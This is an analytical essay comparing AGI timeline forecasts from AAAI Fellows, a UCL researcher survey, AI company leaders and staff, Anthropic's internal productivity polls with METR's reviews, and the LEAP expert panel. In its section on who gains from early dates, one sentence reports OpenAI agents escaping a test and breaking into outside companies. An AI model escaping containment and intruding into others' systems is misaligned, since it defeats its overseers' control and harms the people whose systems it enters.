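The earlier AAAI poll did ask about timing. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected to Nick Bostrom's use of expert surveys in the book *Superintelligence* and wanted his own data. In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, who have usually made major contributions to AI for a decade or more. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records that 80 Fellows replied.

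| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni argued in *MIT Technology Review* that 25 years is beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that few experts therefore see AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell, one of the 80 Fellows, replied sharply in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the experts who weren't worried.

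Dafoe and Russell point out that Etzioni never asked about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically for humanity. The Fellows' dates also do not contradict Müller and Bostrom's survey. More than half of its respondents thought it would take over 25 years to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI, so one would expect most people to place superintelligence at least that far off. Dafoe and Russell add that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

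They are right about the survey, although "inevitable" is stronger than anything the Fellows said. Its main flaw was the answer options. A Fellow who expected superintelligence in 2042 had to tick the same box, "more than 25 years", as one who expected it in 2900, and two-thirds of respondents ticked it. Each Fellow also gave a single answer with no probability, so someone who thought there was a 40% chance by 2041 would probably have ticked that box too. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He defended his data as unique but did not address the argument about the answer options. He and Russell later served together on the 2025 panel.

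The poll supports only a modest finding about the short term. None of the 80 Fellows thought superintelligence would most likely arrive by 2026, and just six thought it would by 2041.

### University College London's survey

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a UCL survey that deliberately avoids forecasts. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from a list of 165,226 who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. The analysis covers 4,260 responses from 92 countries, and 77% of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The sample was broader than AI Impacts' because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire.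 The 5,318 who finished it were 5.3% of those invited.

Most of the questions concerned risks, benefits and responsibilities. One asked whether "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% said neither. A majority also agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Tech Brew (2025) reports that four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. It also notes that the survey predates reasoning models.

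The 51% who called AGI inevitable are compatible with the 76% in the AAAI poll who doubted that scaling would produce it, since a person can hold both views. If the same group of people had given both answers, at least 27% of them (51 + 76 − 100) would have held both. The two polls asked different people at different times, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that many academics expect AGI to come from something other than bigger models.

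Respondents who called AGI inevitable were much more likely to want fast development, and only 2% of them named hype as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 10% of those who disagreed. UCL did not define AGI, so some of the 51% may have been expressing general enthusiasm for the technology rather than a considered view that machines will match people at most work.

O'Donovan and colleagues say they did not ask for predictions mainly because forecasting surveys "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science and treat researchers as if they had privileged access to the future. They single out AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which they say framed its questions in ways that undermine its findings. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, says the value of the answers "lay not in their predictive power" but in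 what they reveal about how researchers see current risks.

The complaint about hidden diversity is fairer to the headlines than to the data. AI Impacts' respondents gave several points on a probability curve, which let Adamczewski show how deeply they were split. UCL's agree-or-disagree question can't reveal such a split, because a respondent who is 55% sure of AGI in 2150 and one who is certain of it by 2030 could both have agreed. "AGI is inevitable" is also a prediction, but it has no date or definition. The complaint about privileged access is stronger, because researchers' answers change so much with the wording.

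The team also draws on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who argued that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step removed. They conclude that their survey supports this, but the support is thin. Respondents at companies were more likely than university researchers to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which fits the idea if company researchers count as closer to the technology. But they were also more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and the paper doesn't compare how certain respondents were by their distance from the technology. Still, if MacKenzie is right, a confident forecast from an investor or a commentator deserves less weight than its tone suggests.

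In the autumn of 2023, the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University asked experts and analysts whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. The 231 people who answered its AGI questions split almost evenly. Each half may have been certain of its answer, so the split shouldn't be read as a 50% chance by 2040.

### Academics' incentives and what they can see

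Funding and interest dried up during the AI winters, after researchers had promised too much. AAAI says the field "learned to be careful and avoid speculating about the future" as a result. Philosophers such as Bostrom did the speculating instead. Before deep learning took off, even many machine-learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" for their own work. The incentive still favours late dates, because a professor who wrongly predicts AGI by 2030 will look foolish in 2030, while one who says "not for decades" will probably have retired before anyone can check. This caution has misled academics at least once. The panel's ethics and safety chapter says that even five years earlier, most AI researchers "would have laughed" at the idea of guiding a leading system's behavior with instructions in plain English. That is the panel's recollection rather than survey data, but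 its members have no obvious reason to make their own field look bad. Still, the field has wrongly predicted imminent breakthroughs several times, so it has good grounds for caution.

Academics may also favour their own research programmes. The AAAI's members include many people who have spent their careers on logic, planning or robotics, and much of that work will matter less if scaling alone leads to AGI. Among those who answered the questions on embodied AI, 74% said it was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and 75% said embodiment was important for the future of AI. These two groups probably overlap heavily. The influence could also run the other way, since researchers may have chosen logic or robotics because they already doubted that learning from data would be enough.

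The 2023 AI Impacts survey offers a rough test of whether loyalty to a rival research programme pushes people's HLMI dates back by decades. Two of the four venues it added that year were the AAAI's own conference and IJCAI, where older approaches to AI have more of a following. If loyalty had that effect, some of it should have shown up in the added venues, but authors from those venues gave almost the same date as the others. The test isn't clean, because another of the added venues, ICLR, is a deep-learning conference.

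Academics' clearest disadvantage is their limited access to the leading models, which are too large and expensive for universities to build, as AAAI acknowledges. More and more researchers work for companies, where the hardware is. One of UCL's respondents said their biggest worry was that the "leading edge of research is not in universities". Limited access matters more for short-term forecasts. Someone who has seen next year's model has a real advantage in predicting whether AGI will arrive within three years, but almost none in predicting whether it will arrive by 2050 or 2060.

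Academics have no "duty to shareholders", in the AAAI's words, and a professor's salary doesn't depend on investors believing that AGI is close. But academics are only partly independent of industry. Some professors also work for companies, including one panel member who divides his time between the University of Texas and Sony, and the AAAI itself asks in the report whether partnerships with industry would create too large a conflict of interest. O'Donovan and colleagues found less difference between academic and industry researchers than their incentives would suggest. They asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's text and images, a question on which companies have a lot of money at stake. Among academic researchers, 47% said yes, compared with 43% of industry researchers. If employers have so little influence on ordinary researchers' views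 there, they may not have much influence on their AGI forecasts either, though this reasoning doesn't extend to company leaders.

Academics also cover more of the field than any one company does, which helps most when the forecast includes physical work. Forecasts of HLMI have to account for robots, and the AAAI's roboticists have spent decades learning how hard those are to build. Their doubts matter less for LEAP's version of AGI, which excludes physical tasks. The panel is also more hopeful in its chapter on embodied AI than the 76% might suggest. It writes that researchers can't yet build a robot that performs at a human level across a broad range of tasks, but that they may already have "some (or most?)" of the building blocks, and it sees no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

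## Forecasts from company leaders and staff

Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expect AGI, or something like it, within years rather than decades. They have seen models that outsiders haven't, and they also have investors to persuade and engineers to recruit. Their employees share much of that knowledge and some of those interests, but few have published a date.

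### What the leaders have forecast

| Leader | When | What he forecast | Date given | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | Possible, but may take longer |
| Amodei | October 2024 | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026 | Could take much longer |
| Hassabis | March 2025 | AGI | Five to ten years | None |
| Altman | October 2025 | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal that OpenAI might miss |
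| Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | As little as one to two years | Could be considerably further off |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years | None |

Amodei avoids the term AGI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* instead describes "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works through a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It doesn't need a body, so it could arrive well before HLMI, which includes physical tasks. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but neither of Altman's dates in the table is a forecast of when such systems will arrive.

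Only Hassabis's date has clearly moved earlier. In March 2025 his estimate was between 2030 and 2035, and by October 2026 it was late 2028 or 2029. Amodei's date has moved later, from 2026 to around 2027, which leaves powerful AI about as far off as when he first wrote about it. But both of Amodei's dates were the earliest he thought plausible. Someone who gives powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2035 can honestly say that it could come "as early as 2026", and the statement won't be proved wrong if 2026 ends without it.

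Altman's forecasts are harder to compare because their target keeps changing. Two thousand days from his September 2024 essay is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. A year later he was talking about automated research instead. According to tokenfeed, a satirical news site, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since replaced the goal of fully autonomous research with a "tandem" of humans and machines, calling the automation of everything unfulfilling and dangerous. That goal concerns what OpenAI wants to build, so Altman could have adopted it without changing his mind about what will be possible in 2028.

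Company leaders rarely give probabilities, so reviewers have had to guess at them. 80,000 Hours estimated that, as of January 2025, leaders saw a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, but noted that their definition of AGI was unclear. It also summarized their forecasts as two to five years, or 2027 to 2030. A year later, Sarma and colleagues summarized the forecasts of some leaders at frontier companies as one to four years, again 2027 to 2030. The two summaries may draw on different remarks, but they suggest that the leaders as a group kept their dates fairly steady during 2025.

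### What 1,171 employees signed

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It is the largest published expression of staff opinion on how close the companies are to automating their own research. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signatories add that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress, but that AI might improve faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI progress.

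The statement contains no date or probability, and it doesn't mention AGI. Its claim about automation describes what the companies believe, so an employee could sign without sharing that belief. Someone who gave automated research a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 could reasonably have signed, and so could someone who expected it the following spring.

People signed the statement because they supported a policy, so the list of signatories isn't a sample of staff opinion either. An engineer who thinks automated research is thirty years away had little reason to sign, and one who thinks it is imminent but distrusts governments might have refused. A copy of the list saved on 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The statement doesn't give the number of employees who could have signed. If 5,000 could have, nearly a quarter did, but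 if 50,000 could have, about 2% did.

The list also doesn't separate staff from leaders. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came closest to making a forecast, writing that the frontier companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

Among the less senior signatories, Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that the speed of progress still surprises her every few months, however often she updates her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, who has spent three years evaluating AI capabilities at Google, called the recent pace "a shock". A well-calibrated forecaster should be surprised about as often by slow progress as by fast progress, so someone who is always surprised by fast progress has been underestimating it. If many employees are like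 Chan, staff may have predicted too little progress while their chief executives predicted too much. But only 76 signatories left comments, and those shocked by the pace had the most reason to write one.

### Polls inside Anthropic

Anthropic has polled its own staff several times, partly to judge whether its models need stricter safeguards. The polls below asked how much AI already helps the people who build it, not when AGI will arrive. That help matters for timelines because a model that speeds up research brings forward the next model.

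| When | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Engineers and researchers | Productivity gain from Claude | 50% |
| Late 2025 | Heavy users of Claude | Productivity with AI against without it | Median 2 times, mean over 3 times |
| Early 2026 | 16 employees | Whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher | Nobody said so after follow-up questions |
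| April 2026 | Employees | Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times |
| October 2026 | Employees voting on Slack | Speed at their own work with the best internal model | 12 times on average |

Anthropic reported the 50% gain and said its staff used Claude in 60% of their work. The figures for heavy users come from a system card, the document a company publishes with a model to describe its abilities and risks. In the forum post *wunan's Shortform*, wunan quotes these figures and suspects they are inflated.

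The poll of 16 employees mattered most. Most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model can do research by itself had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on this survey to conclude that the model couldn't. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, obtained the questions. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the crucial one, which was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 privately thought the chance was 45% or 1%.

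Five of the 16 initially gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a "no". The correct result was 15 people below 50% and one unknown.

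The framing also favoured low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level. The table with the crucial question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR saw no sign that the follow-ups had strongly pressured anyone, and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though mainly because of outside evidence such as its own tests. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance".

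These flaws would all make the model look less capable. A company benefits from sounding close to AGI when it talks to investors, but from sounding further away when it is deciding whether a model needs expensive safeguards. It is therefore too simple to correct insiders' reports by assuming that they exaggerate.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

The fourfold figure for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, caused a dispute over what staff had been asked. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticises Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about the survey, not even the question. Read most literally, the figure means that Anthropic would be equally happy with either its current AI tools or no AI and employees who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four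 times as fast. The post considers that very unlikely and guesses that the equivalent speed-up is 1.55 times.

The post also has a formula for turning such a figure into faster AI progress. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people, so the author raises the speed-up of the staff to the power of 0.55. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, the author estimates, and the rest from bigger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. For a fourfold speed-up:

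- algorithmic research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.1 times as fast
- AI progress as a whole goes 2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3, or about 1.75 times as fast

If staff worked 1.55 times as fast, AI progress would go only about 1.2 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. Anthropic had said that doubling would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it observed, so either Anthropic models research very differently or its survey wasn't measuring the same thing.

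Staff voted with emoji in October's Slack polls, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts their average answer of 12 with METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Brinsa is right that feeling twelve times faster at a desk is different from building better models twelve times faster, but the two figures conflict less than they seem to. In Redwood's formula, a real twelvefold speed-up makes AI progress about 2.9 times as fast. With the other exponents that the formula's author considers plausible, 0.3 and 0.7, the result ranges from 1.7 to 4.1. METR's estimate falls within that range, so it doesn't prove the staff wrong.

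The better reason to doubt the twelve is that people take on different work when some tasks become quicker. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more of them. Suppose an experiment that used to take 16 hours to set up now takes one. The researcher is 16 times faster at setting it up, but she wouldn't have run it before, so the company has gained only a minor experiment for an hour of her time. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

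### How well developers judged AI's effect on their own work

In early 2025, METR tested whether people who regularly use AI know how much it helps them. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

| | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Developers' prediction beforehand | 24% less |
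| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers' estimates were off by about 40 percentage points and barely changed after they did the work. The economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR asked for predictions did no better, expecting AI to cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust everyone's impressions of AI's effect, and it gives no reason to trust outsiders' impressions over users'.

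The trial was also small, and it tested early 2025 tools on large projects that the developers already knew well. In a post about how it publicised the result, METR (2025) concedes that any short summary of such a finding is "necessarily inaccurate".

The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast (taking 20% less time) but were actually working 0.84 times as fast (taking 19% longer), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If respondents to Anthropic's polls made the same error, the 50% gain that staff reported in 2025 would disappear and the fourfold gain would fall to roughly 2.7. There is no good reason to expect the same factor for different people using much better tools, but an error of that size is clearly possible.

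METR started a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but had to redesign it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that many developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI were probably the most likely to decline, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. These problems weaken the results. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, but both margins of error included no effect.

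So the original slowdown probably no longer holds, and nobody has measured the current effect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that tried to avoid the recruitment problem by giving every participant an AI model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants had eight hours to make the same training software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot used a single task and compared Fable 5 with an older model rather than with no AI, but the result supports the staff's impression that newer models help them a good deal more.

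The trend in Anthropic's polls may be more reliable than the figures in any one poll. If staff always overstate their speed by about the same factor, a rise from one poll to the next is still real. But Anthropic asked a different question of a different group each time, so the polls can't show how large the rise has been.

### What insiders know

The main reason to listen to the companies is that they have information they keep private. Anthropic gave outsiders a rare look at some of it in December 2026, when Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any further training. He was responding to Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's figures in November. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, notes that Anthropic's charts include three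 unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. In early December, anyone who judged progress only by released models was therefore about four months behind.

Anthropic also disclosed that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing power used to train its models. It trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the largest models could still have used more, since Anthropic said only "most".

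This matters for forecasts based on computing power. Suppose an outsider believed that a model took 4 × 10^26 operations to train when it took 10^26. She would underestimate the efficiency of the training methods by a factor of four, because she would attribute their gains to hardware. If she had calculated that AGI needs 10^30 operations, the correct number would be 2.5 × 10^29. With training runs growing fourfold a year, AGI would come one year earlier than she forecast.

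The two secrets amount to a four-month head start and a one-year correction, which can't explain the twenty-year gap between Hassabis's forecast and that of the median expert on LEAP's panel.

Private evidence about the pace of progress could deserve far more weight. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they found scores on a broad index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If AGI were 20 years away at the old pace, it would be 18 years away at 1.1 times that pace, 10 at twice the pace and 7 at 2.9 times.

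That assumes the new pace lasts and that scores on well-specified tasks track progress towards AGI, neither of which is certain. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. METR (2026) also thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research.

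People who saw the private evidence still disagreed about it. METR's team was not unanimous that the pace had doubled, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". Insiders know relevant things that outsiders don't, but they can evidently still disagree widely about what those things mean.

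Outsiders would still want to see the companies' internal evidence. The Redwood post estimates that AI will be able to fully automate coding in about 4 years. That estimate would fall to 1.3 years if the fourfold productivity gain turned out to be real, mainly because the gain would show that models were already more capable than they looked. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* admits that the world can't see inside AI companies and proposes that the company regularly publish figures, including the share of its AI research that AI performs. As companies publish more of this information, there will be less reason to defer to their leaders.

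Leaders and staff know different things. Most Anthropic employees get to use new models before the public does, so an engineer may know more than the chief executive about what the models can do. The chief executive knows more about budgets, chip orders and negotiations with investors, which also affect when AGI arrives.

### Who gains from an early date

In June 2026, Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself without meaningful human involvement. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was then worth almost a trillion dollars and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The belief that AGI is near supports such a valuation. It also helps with hiring, because engineers who could work anywhere may prefer a company they expect to make history.

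Company forecasts can be skewed even when everyone is sincere. People who think AGI is fifty years off don't usually found companies to build it, and they are less likely to join one. Those who do join work with colleagues who made the same choice, and many own shares whose value depends on that choice being right. Agreement among a thousand employees may therefore be little more informative than agreement among fifty. The same is true of chief executives, who follow each other's announcements and compete for the same investors.

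Investment makes the bias harder to remove. Sarma and colleagues treat capital investment as a signal about AGI because investors stand to lose money if they are wrong, but they also list reflexivity, the tendency of forecasts to shape what they predict, among the limitations of current methods. If a chief executive says AGI is three years away and investors pay for more data centres as a result, a forecaster who sees the spending and moves her date earlier has counted the chief executive's opinion a second time. However, the new data centres will speed up research, so a forecast that started as salesmanship can become more accurate because investors believed it.

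The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies they study. That is hard to arrange when the companies control the evidence. Anthropic did not pay METR for its assessment, but it gave METR free use of its models. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic before or during the work and declined it. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access.

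Some insiders also seem to speak against their employers' interests. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented under the July statement that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. That month, after OpenAI's own agents escaped a test and broke into outside companies, Altman said that the industry may have to pace AI development so that society can adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A real slowdown would cost all of these companies money, so such warnings are hard to dismiss as advertising.

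A warning that a product may be too powerful also implies to investors that it is powerful, so these statements are not simply candid admissions. The July statement asked only for the tools to slow down, and Anthropic's June piece on AI that builds its successors asked for "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development, as quoted in Scientific American. A company gives up nothing under either request until someone uses the option. Employees who signed the July statement alongside their own chief executive or chief scientist were not defying anyone, although the 267 anonymous signatories may have felt that they were.

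A statement against the speaker's own interest is more useful when it is about the size of the effect. The Redwood author believes that Anthropic employees who have thought carefully about the question put the gain from AI closer to 1.5 times than to the 4 times in the company's system card. This account is second-hand, but those employees would have had no obvious reason to play down their own company's product.

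Someone who automatically marked down every claim from an AI company would have adjusted Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in the wrong direction. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just under two, and it called exceeding two "plausible", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A twofold acceleration matters under Anthropic's safety policy, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

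## Panels that ask several groups the same questions

Company leaders, conference authors and AAAI members have answered different questions in different years, so nobody can tell how much of their disagreement comes from the people and how much from the wording or the date. A panel that asks several groups the same question in the same few weeks rules out wording and timing as explanations. If its economists then name a later year than its engineers, the cause must be chance or something about the particular economists and engineers who took part.

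Asking several groups the same questions is more useful for comparing their forecasts than for judging whether the dates are accurate, because wording that makes everyone answer twenty years too early leaves the gaps between groups unchanged. A panel also cannot show that a profession causes a view, because economists who agree to answer monthly questions about AI may think differently from those who decline.

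### How LEAP recruits and questions its members

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025, partly to make such comparisons. Murphy and colleagues describe how it found its members and how many from each group answered at least one of the first three surveys:

| Group | Where the institute looked | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Most-cited AI authors; authors of top-rated papers at leading conferences | 76 |
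| Industry staff | Contributors to frontier models; staff of heavily funded AI companies | 76 |
| Economists | Most-cited authors on AI and technology; an existing panel of prominent US economists; conferences on AI | 68 |
| Policy experts | Research staff at think tanks and similar institutions | 119 |
| Superforecasters | Top 2% in a year of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament, or a strong record on a public forecasting site | 60 |
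| Public | Engaged participants in the institute's earlier studies | 1,400 |

The institute also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend others. It sorts experts by their current employer, so a professor who has moved to an AI company counts as industry. It weights the experts' answers so that the panel resembles the people it set out to invite.

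Each monthly survey has five or six questions, with background information and past figures where they exist. Some questions ask for the probability of an event. Others ask for a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI. For these, members give a low, a middle and a high estimate, with a 25% chance that the true figure will be below the low one and a 25% chance that it will be above the high one. Members also explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, although the institute pays experts $2,000 a year and superforecasters $1,000.

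Members can also win prizes for accuracy, calculated so that they do best by reporting what they really believe. The prizes give them a reason to think hard about questions that the institute can settle within a year or two, but do little to encourage careful forecasts about 2050.

### The AGI dates of spring 2026

In LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median AGI date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Those dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing on AGI before 2100. Factoring in the 80% chance of that lowers the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40% and moves their median to about 2057.

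The correction is larger for later dates. It moves the year by which experts give AGI a 25% chance only from 2039 to about 2042, but it moves the 75% year past 2065, beyond the range of the published figures. For superforecasters, the same multiplication gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the wave doesn't include the superforecasters' quartiles, but if their answers are spread out like the experts', their unconditional median is about 2054.

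Multiplying two medians is a shortcut, and it can go badly wrong. Here are three imaginary panellists:

| | AGI before 2100 | If so, by 2050 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gita | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Hugo | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Ines | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 19% |

The shortcut gives 80% × 50% = 40%, but the median panellist's real probability is 19%. The figures differ because Ines is nearly sure AGI will come but expects it late, while Hugo doubts it will come at all but thinks it could come fairly soon if it does. The shortcut is exact if the people who are surest AGI will come also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. Real panellists probably lean that way, so 40% may well be close. The institute has everyone's individual answers and could publish the exact figure.

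LEAP has since asked about other topics, and two later reports from the Forecasting Research Institute give no new AGI date. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth survey wave, in May and June, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, which closed on 7 July.

### Forecasting the panel's own opinion

The institute asks whether most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than whether it will exist. This lets it score the answers by counting votes, even if people are still arguing in 2050 about whether some system meets the definition.

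If members think the panel might wrongly judge whether AGI has arrived, their answers will be closer to 50% than their real beliefs are. Suppose a member thinks there is a 10% chance that the panel will be wrong, whether or not AGI has arrived. If she gives an 80% chance that a majority will agree before 2100 that it has, her own probability of AGI by then must be 87.5%, because 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. The panel might also be slow to recognize AGI. Someone who expects AGI in 2047 and thinks her colleagues will take three years to accept it should answer 2050.

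It is also unclear who would be voting at the later dates, so members have to imagine the opinion of a panel that may not exist. The institute plans to run LEAP for at least three years, and its first expert respondents were 37 on average, so they will be in their late seventies by 2065.

An earlier question of this type led to a public dispute in November 2025. In LEAP's first wave, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, and Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

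But a share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. The blogger titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had mixed up three questions. The answers to these can be far apart. In an example adapted from the post, a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't.

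- Asked how likely rapid progress is, she should say 23%.
- Asked how likely the panel is to favour "rapid", she should say 23%, since on her view a majority will choose it only if it happens. If she instead thought the panel would vote as a block, with a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" after rapid progress and 20% otherwise, she should say 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.
- Asked what share of the panel will choose "rapid", she should say 36% if the institute scores her on squared error, because that is the average of the possible shares. If it scores her on absolute error, she should say 20%, the share she thinks most likely.

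The institute uses squared error, but probably few respondents worked this out during the survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel said afterwards that he had misread the question. If the researchers confused the three questions, as titotal argues, many respondents probably did too, and nobody can tell what the 23% measures.

Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, defended the format by arguing that a stubborn panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens gives a more useful answer when asked what his colleagues will say, and that the institute can reward him for being right. This is a fair reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know what those colleagues believe. A forecast that half the panel will say "rapid" could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely, or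 from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. titotal proposes asking people directly for their own probability, then adding a question about the panel for scoring.

Karger also said that the error did not greatly affect the paper's results, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the criticism applied to one of 18 questions. By early December the institute had corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now describe the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose "rapid".

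LEAP's later AGI forecast is another reason not to read the 23% as a probability. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and robots can help in any home or factory. That is at least as demanding as LEAP's definition of AGI, yet in spring 2026 the panel's figures implied only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the mismatch may arise because panelists only had to pick the closest of three scenarios, and the world could be closest to the rapid scenario while still falling well short of it.

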